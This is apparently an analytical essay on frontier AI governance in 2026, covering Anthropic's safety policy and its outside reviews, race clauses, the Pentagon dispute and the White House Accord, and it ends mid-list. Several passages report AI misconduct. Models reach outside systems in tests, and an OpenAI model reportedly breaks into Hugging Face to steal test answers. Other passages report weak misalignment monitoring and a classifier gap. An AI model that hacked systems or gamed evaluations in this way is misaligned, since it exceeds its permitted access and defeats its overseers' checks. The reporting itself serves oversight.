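A further objection is that Anthropic itself decides whether it has a lead, whether its competitors are careful and whether its own safety argument is strong, and it has a commercial interest in the answers. In the three-developer example, A should continue only if it is more careful than its likely replacements, and a company's own staff may find that easy to believe. An earlier decision also gives reason for concern. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements so that they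 no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers came mainly from misuse by large numbers of users, or from the models' own behaviour, and depended little on theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but Anthropic was judging a standard it was about to apply to itself.

The new policy partly addresses this problem. Anthropic must choose external reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements. But they cannot order a delay, and a full review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

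Critics can also argue that Anthropic gave up the advantage of binding itself in advance. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a commitment led the rival to take more care. Anthropic answers with its collective action argument, that an absolute promise could oblige it to make the world less safe. The two positions depend on different beliefs about rivals. A binding commitment works if rivals respond by becoming more careful, and backfires if they take over the work. The old policy was a poor test of either belief, since Anthropic could always revise it.

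### Can reports replace a limit?

The new policy relies heavily on publicity, so the reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are a test of it. Most of these reviews come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

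Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the changes METR had reviewed.

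The second report, in August, was less reassuring. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned systems from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Reporting made this failure public, but the failure shows that Anthropic can fall short of its own plan for a long time without knowing.

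In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

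Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the review is sharply critical, which suggests the company was willing to accept embarrassment. Still, a right of veto would make a favourable review less convincing.

In November, after about eleven weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff, METR published a more thorough study of automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from figures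 in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

These reviews show that reports can expose weak reasoning and may lead a company to correct it. They also show that a numerical limit is hard to enforce, since nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. But a rule can specify what a developer must do when the evidence is unclear. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. Under such a rule, a finding that Anthropic's tests might miss a higher risk would be a reason to add safeguards or stop, whereas the present policy lets the company publish the criticism and continue.

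The non-binding goals have had some effect. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months before its target date. The goal was for the system to match or outperform everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. This shows that public goals can motivate useful work when meeting them does not require a developer to fall behind, but it is little evidence about whether they would make a developer wait when that would mean falling behind.

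### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was concerned that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety. It said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

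This promise would apply when OpenAI was behind, and Anthropic's lead clause applies when Anthropic is ahead, so the two could reinforce each other. If OpenAI stopped competing with Anthropic, Anthropic might gain the lead that obliges it to wait. But OpenAI would first have to judge its rival both trustworthy and close to success, which would mean giving up the race. A company could also avoid the promise by deciding that no rival is careful enough.

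The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

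Google DeepMind has a vaguer clause. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not specify how many others must adopt them or how it would announce a change.

| Clause | What triggers it | Effect | If the evidence is unclear |
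|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lead | No competitor is close | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic, matching | Every close competitor is careful | Match them, delaying if necessary | No promise to delay |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful project is close to AGI | Stop competing and assist it | Keep competing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards may weaken | Safeguards stay in place |
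| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | It may not follow its own | Not specified |

### Tightening and loosening

Anthropic's matching clause tightens its safeguards when rivals are careful, while OpenAI's framework loosens its own when rivals are not. If every developer knew exactly what the others were doing, both policies could amount to being as careful as one's rivals. When information is poor, a developer with a tightening clause need not restrain itself until it has evidence that others are careful, while one with a loosening clause stays restrained until it has evidence that they are not. Since frontier developers keep much of their work secret, a developer's default level of restraint often matters more than the condition for changing it.

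A tightening clause can reward rivals for being careful. Suppose a rival would lose 2 units by adopting strong safeguards, but gain 3 if this obliged Anthropic to delay. It should adopt them if it is sure of the effect. But Anthropic's clause applies only if every close competitor is careful. If there is one other competitor, with an 80% chance of being careful, the rival's expected gain is 2.4 units and it should still adopt the safeguards. If there are two others, each with an independent 80% chance, the expected gain falls to 1.92 and it should not. A single competitor that is likely to hold out can therefore remove every rival's incentive to adopt safeguards.

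Tightening clauses can also produce a deadlock if Anthropic and a rival each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence that the other is, because neither is obliged to go first. In an assurance game, both may keep racing even though each would prefer that both wait. A unilateral commitment by Anthropic would solve this, because a rival that knows Anthropic will wait does best to wait too.

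A unilateral commitment works less well in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers play the earlier game for three rounds. If one company always waits, its rival earns 15 by training (5 a round) and 9 by waiting (3 a round). If the company starts by waiting but stops waiting after its rival trains, the rival earns only 7 by training from the start (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others). A loosening clause can therefore deter carelessness by making it less profitable. The deterrent is weaker near the end of a race, because the company has no chance to respond to a rival that trains in the last round.

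When a developer loosens its safeguards in response to a rival, it punishes the rival but also endangers the public. It may also be wrong about the rival. If each of three developers has a 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has released a dangerous system, there is a 27% chance that at least one will do so in a given year. Its weaker safeguards may then give the others a real reason to loosen theirs. OpenAI's policy makes this less likely by requiring the company to confirm the facts and announce the change.

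The requirement that loosening must not meaningfully raise the overall risk can still allow a meaningful rise when several developers loosen their policies. Five developers could each add 0.3 points, consider the amount too small to matter, and together add 1.5. Similarly, in Glover's example, each bandit takes only one bean from each villager, but together the bandits take all the villagers' food.

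These clauses can still guide a developer that competes for power, if it writes them with these effects in mind. It can start with strong safeguards and require outside confirmation before relaxing them. It can respond to a careless rival by withholding benefits such as technical help or a share in a joint project, instead of weakening its own safeguards. It can also be the first to publish evidence about its safeguards, because a rival with a matching clause will need that evidence before its clause can apply.

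## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

In late February 2026, the same week it withdrew its promise to pause training, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use its models. This time the pressure came from its own government, which could damage the company far more than any rival could.

### From contract talks to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

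Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to every supplier. Under Hegseth's heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services.

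On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the military, its partners and other agencies, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

Two days later Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. On surveillance, he wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons,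 but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He said the department had not taken up his offer to help make them reliable, and that Anthropic would help with the handover if the department preferred another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal notice, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei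 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". The Pentagon had other suppliers too. Defense One (2026) had reported in January that the Pentagon planned to offer its staff Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

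### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and a label under an older law on national security systems | A label under a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Early ruling | Blocked the orders and the label (26 March) | Refused to suspend the label (8 April) |
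| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims (27 August) | For the department, by 2 to 1 (25 September) |

In San Francisco, much of the department's evidence proved weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The department stopped defending this claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, or even see what the military asks it. The department then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but it tests each version before using it, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other company's model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin attributed that distrust mainly to the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also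 said that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington judges were more deferential. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) quotes their April order, in which they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases of AI during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label.

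Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has a judgment against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, but it has lost its challenge to the department's power to keep Claude out of the department's own supply chain.

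### The case for the department

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and the armed forces have to obey them. If every supplier could add its own limits, what the military could do in a war would depend on the consciences of a few executives, and a commander under attack might not have time to call them for an exception. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael gave this charge some support when he testified that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

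Thayer (2026) makes the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it provides critical technology and keeps control over lawful uses of it.

Hegseth also argued that the military had to adopt AI quickly. He described military AI as a race, wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An army that waits for perfect software may lose soldiers to an enemy that did not wait. This is a sound reason to accept some errors in a tool that sorts intelligence reports, if analysts check the results, but a weaker reason to accept them in a weapon that fires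 without anyone checking. Hegseth did not estimate either risk or distinguish between such uses, whereas Anthropic objected to only two uses.

The democratic argument is the stronger one. If the law on surveillance is out of date, as Amodei says, Congress should change it. But Anthropic did not stop Congress from legislating or the department from buying elsewhere. The argument supports the government's right to choose its suppliers, which Amodei conceded, but not a right to punish a company for declining to supply it. The argument is stronger while a supplier is hard to replace, because a sudden withdrawal could disrupt operations. A handover period deals with that problem, and both sides accepted one.

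The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the limits would have restricted the military little, and the dispute was mostly over who had the authority to set them.

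### Why "cannot" becomes "at what cost"

A company can do everything in its power to prevent mass surveillance and still fail, because the result depends on other people. But it can nearly always refuse to supply a model for mass surveillance, whatever its rivals do, because that only requires it not to act. It can also keep many prohibitions like this at once, whereas goals such as preventing surveillance compete for its money and staff. So when a company says it *cannot* keep a prohibition, it usually means that it would have to give up too much to do so.

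However, under the Defense Production Act, Anthropic might have had to either supply Claude or break the law. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms on military systems, so it could refuse to agree to the two uses but could not guarantee that nobody would use Claude for them.

Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of its agreement with the department, which was worth at most $200 million. Most of the loss would have come from contractors and other customers leaving because of the ban. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because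 she had blocked the ban by then.

This dispute complicates the realist's view that developers compete with no common authority over them. Anthropic faced such an authority, and it made restraint harder. Hobbes hoped that a common power would make it safe for people to keep the rules of peace, but he said less about what a company should do when that power wants it to drop a rule.

The training standard is also a prohibition, so the same reasoning applies to it. A developer can nearly always refrain from training a model, but it may lose its lead over its rivals by doing so. Anthropic risked a great deal of revenue in 2026, but it could keep developing its models.

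### Conviction, responsibility and dirty hands

The German sociologist Max Weber described two ways of judging such a choice in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of an action, including those caused by other people's failings. Weber thought politicians needed an ethic of responsibility because they work with power and violence. But he also found it moving when a mature person who fully feels that responsibility reaches a point of saying, "Here I stand; I can do no other."

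Amodei's statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree sounds like conviction. His objection about weapons is largely based on responsibility, since he predicted that unreliable systems would endanger troops and civilians. That limit could lapse once the systems become reliable. His objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the technology worked perfectly, because he thinks the practice is incompatible with democratic values.

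If responsibility is the standard, Anthropic must also answer for what the department did after the refusal. If the department gave the same work to a less careful supplier, Americans might be worse off than if Anthropic had stayed and argued. Hegseth is answerable in the same way, because an official who puts speed ahead of alignment is responsible for the accidents he could have foreseen.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer considered a harder case in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). A leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where bombs are hidden in the capital. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order but would still have done something wrong, and that a good leader would know this and feel guilty. He found Weber's hero unsatisfying because the hero suffers only in private, and he wanted a way for others to hold such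 a leader to account.

Anthropic could have dirtied its hands, in Walzer's sense, by accepting the department's terms in the hope of restraining it from within. But Walzer's leader can cite an emergency, and Anthropic could not, because the department said it wanted neither of the disputed uses. Walzer's leader also acts on behalf of the public, whereas nobody elected Amodei. That supports the department's view that such trade-offs belong to officials, but it also gave Amodei less reason than an official to do wrong for the public's sake.

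Officials may one day face a real emergency in which only an autonomous weapon would save a city, such as an attack by a swarm of drones too fast for human gunners. Walzer's argument would allow them to use the weapon, but they would still have to answer for any civilians it killed by mistake. A clause that permits "any lawful use" determines what the supplier may object to, but it doesn't relieve officials of that responsibility.

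### Did the refusal change anything?

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, much as the older chemist told George that someone else would take the job. The department needs only one supplier to agree. If three other companies could do the work, and Anthropic's example gave each an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse would be 0.8%. Anthropic's refusal is therefore unlikely to have blocked either use, and any effect it had probably came about in some other way.

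| Possible effect | Evidence that would show it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The military delays or gives up one of the uses | Records of tests and deployments, with signs that the lack of Claude made the difference | The department denies wanting either use |
| Rivals obtain similar limits | Binding terms that the department had rejected before the dispute | OpenAI's deal reportedly had a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed |
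| Other companies become readier to refuse | Later refusals that cite this one | Rivals' employees backed Anthropic, but trade groups said their members feared similar punishment |
| The law protects companies that refuse | A new statute or a final court ruling | The two courts ruled for different sides |

Supporting briefs are weak evidence, because people can sign one without giving up a contract. A rival's contract would be better evidence if it contained limits that the military could not waive on its own. Even then, the rival might have obtained those limits anyway.

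The government's behaviour suggests that Claude was not fully replaceable. In April, when the Washington court declined to suspend the label, Anthropic was briefing officials on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it. An agency that still wants a company's models has a reason to bargain with it. But this shows only that Anthropic had some leverage, and there is no public sign that the company has used it to win back the two limits.

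So far, the dispute has most clearly affected companies' right to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Lin's ruling, if it stands, would make refusal less risky for the next company. The Washington ruling makes it riskier, and Anthropic has warned the full court that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for turning down the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

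## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Technology executives had been suggesting that the industry slow down or risk losing control of its models, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). On 29 September 2026, President Trump met several of them and released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety pact with one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump and Dario Amodei both signed it, seven months after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, which Trump told federal agencies to adopt the same day. The accord covers present frontier models and contains no request to slow down.

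Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump signed as president.

### Four layers of control

Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
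2. An internal team, with the power to do its job, checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord's wording on hacking responds to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems.

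The third layer is weaker than it sounds, because each company decides what its controls are meant to do. A filter designed to stop 60% of dangerous requests would be operating as intended even if it let the other 40% through. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. Cofone had already observed in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) that AI providers increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the accord mentions no penalties, and that companies can apparently choose their evaluators and keep the findings private.

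The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps either way. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took Sacks to mean that the job was done.

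Little is publicly known about compliance since then. A few days after the signing, Trump announced a government "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), but this fulfilled none of the companies' promises. METR's November review of Anthropic looks like the outside assessment in the third layer, but METR had begun that work before the Accord. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. To show that the Accord changed anything, a company would have to identify a control, audit or committee that it would not otherwise have had.

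### Carr on morality and power

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *Newsweek* objected that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. E. H. Carr's criticism is more serious because it doesn't depend on anyone being a hypocrite.

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, Carr argued that people's moral ideas reflect their interests and circumstances, usually without their noticing. He concluded that theories of social morality are always "the product of a dominant group", which comes to identify its own good with that of the whole community and has better means than anyone else of spreading that view. People who challenge the group then appear to be attacking the community. Carr's main economic example was free trade. Nineteenth-century Britain, the leading manufacturer, sincerely recommended it to everyone, but countries that wanted to build up their own industries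 behind tariffs had reason to disagree.

The Accord fits this pattern in some ways. The signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and presented this as good for Americans and the world. This arrangement leaves the companies in charge of their own standards. It also suits a president who wants American dominance in AI, because he can offer the public some reassurance without slowing the industry. Anyone who asks for a law now seems to doubt a promise the companies have already made.

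Turning the layers into law could suit the signatories too, since smaller rivals would find the audits harder to afford. But a rule that benefits the strong can still protect other people, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out about industry-wide safety rules. Carr also thought his criticism was not enough by itself, writing that a consistent realist has no goal to pursue and no ground for action. He thought that those who profit most from an order can preserve it only by making concessions to those who profit least. As concessions, the signatories promised to spend money on oversight and to let outsiders examine their controls, but no company promised to delay a model, limit its training or cancel a release. A company could keep every promise in the Accord without falling behind its rivals, so the Accord is a poor test of whether a standard of restraint can survive competition.

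### Telling sincerity from evasion

A company may sign a voluntary pact because it wants to be safe, because it wants to avoid a law, or both. Evidence helps distinguish these motives only if a sincere company and an evasive one would behave differently.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or evasive. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of evasive ones would sign the Accord, signing raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose an audit has bad results, which 40% of sincere companies and 5% of evasive ones would publish. Publishing them raises the chance from 50% to 89%, and keeping them secret lowers it to 39%.

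A company would best show its sincerity by holding back a model because its auditor objected, even though a rival was about to release a similar one. Lobbying would also be evidence, since a company that wants to be bound should support a bill that makes the four layers compulsory, while one that wants to avoid a law would cite the Accord as a reason to reject the bill.

The evidence so far suggests that different signatories had different motives. In July, after an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules. This counts against the idea that they all signed merely to escape regulation, and Amodei's remark that the pact was "a start" is consistent with that report. The administration more openly offered an alternative to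 law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The record of two earlier pledges

Some of the same companies had made voluntary promises before.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
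| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Main promises | Eight, including outside testing, security for model weights and public reporting | Publish a safety framework, and don't build a model whose risks can't be kept within set limits | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Link to law | A "first step" towards binding obligations | Voluntary | Law "may make sense" over time |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored the 16 companies that signed in 2023 against detailed criteria based on the eight commitments. Companies got credit for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%,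 and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but kept quiet about it would get no credit, even though companies have good reasons to keep security details private. But the public can't rely on a promise it can't check, so a low score is still a reason for concern.

A high score wouldn't show that a pledge had worked either. The Accord's six companies each promised four layers, for a total of 24 promises. If they were already keeping 18 when they signed and were keeping 20 a year later, they would score 83%, even though they had kept only two of the six promises that required them to change anything.

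The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024, are closer to the training standard. The companies that signed agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The Accord contains no such promise. The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories, which included five of the Accord's six companies and the Chinese developer Zhipu, whereas the Accord has no Chinese signatory.

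Twelve companies published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge may have prompted up to nine. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, grades all twelve on how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached 52%. Hardly any company specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, though this was close to the core of what the signatories had promised.

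This study graded documents against a demanding outside standard, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. The score also doesn't measure whether companies follow what they wrote. Together, the two studies suggest that a public pledge can get companies to publish something by a deadline but is much less likely to get them to accept a precise limit.

Biden's officials meant the 2023 pledge to lead to law. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and enforcement. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he created a voluntary review of new frontier models before release, which PPC Land (2026) describes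 as coming full circle. Biden's officials made a stronger statement about future law than the Accord's signatories did, yet the order that followed it was revoked.

### Ethics under competitive pressure

A sincere company may set up all four layers and still ignore them when it is in a hurry. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this ethics suppression, meaning that ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. In ethics washing, by contrast, a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible to outsiders.

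Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and asked of each company what ethics structures it had, whether they could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure it faced, whether staff could get a concern reviewed or a product delayed, and how much influence ethics ended up having. All four companies had visible ethics structures, but they were often only advisory. At Google, responsibility was spread across engineering, legal, policy, product and research teams, which made disputes harder to settle. At OpenAI, prominent safety researchers left amid disputes over the pace of deployment. Meta's oversight tended to react to problems after a release. Microsoft had mature review processes and little visible conflict.

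The evidence for these findings is limited. Frimpong worked alone from public sources, without interviews or internal records, and acknowledges that another researcher might have read the same events differently. A bigger problem is that Frimpong chose the companies partly because they faced strong competition and had documented disputes over ethics, so finding disputes at companies under competitive pressure is unsurprising. The study includes no company that faced little competition, so it can't show that competition caused the disputes. The timing also fits poorly at Google, which dismissed the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the present race. At Microsoft, Frimpong infers a risk of suppression largely from the competitive pressure itself.

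The study is more useful as a guide to what an auditor should look for. Having an internal team formally satisfies the second layer, but the team's effectiveness depends on whether it can stop a launch, how long it has to review a model and who decides when a product manager disagrees. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is an example of the failure Frimpong describes, though competition may not have caused it.

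### Promises that other people can cite

Hobbes thought words alone are too weak to hold people to their agreements. But people other than the promiser can also use a public promise. The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which people who publicly justify themselves by appealing to the common good may then have to act accordingly, whatever their motives. If Elster is right, moral language could restrain the powerful even if Carr is correct about why they adopt it.

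Employees may be the first to benefit from the accord. When William Saunders and several colleagues wanted OpenAI to rule out releasing its most dangerous systems, they first had to persuade it to make that commitment. An engineer at one of the six companies who finds a broken control can now point to an executive's signed promise to fix such problems. An outside auditor can cite the text when a company refuses to show how a control works. This helps only if the employee can speak without being punished and the auditor can afford to lose the client.

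Courts and regulators can sometimes enforce a promise that no law required a company to make. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of misleading users about what it did with their personal information. No general privacy law had obliged GeoCities to make those promises, but deceiving consumers was illegal, and the company settled. An AI company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned might face a similar case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", the word the signatories used.

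In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March, weeks before it published a detailed account of its safety tests. The company said it was keeping its commitments. The lawmakers couldn't penalize it, but an accusation that a company broke its own word is harder to dismiss than a complaint that it failed to meet someone else's standard.

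The clearest instance is California's law on frontier AI, enacted on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. The legislature noted that major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. The law requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The voluntary policies gave legislators a model and made it difficult for the companies to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) recommends using voluntary standards this way, and warns that treating them as permanent could produce a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability.

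Under California's law, each developer still writes most of its own framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking a promise to pause, but it can't stop the company from withdrawing the promise first.

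## The plan to slow frontier AI in three steps

On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks before he signed the Accord, Dario Amodei asked the AI industry for what the Accord would leave out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He did not ask anyone to stop training. Developers would take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

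1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
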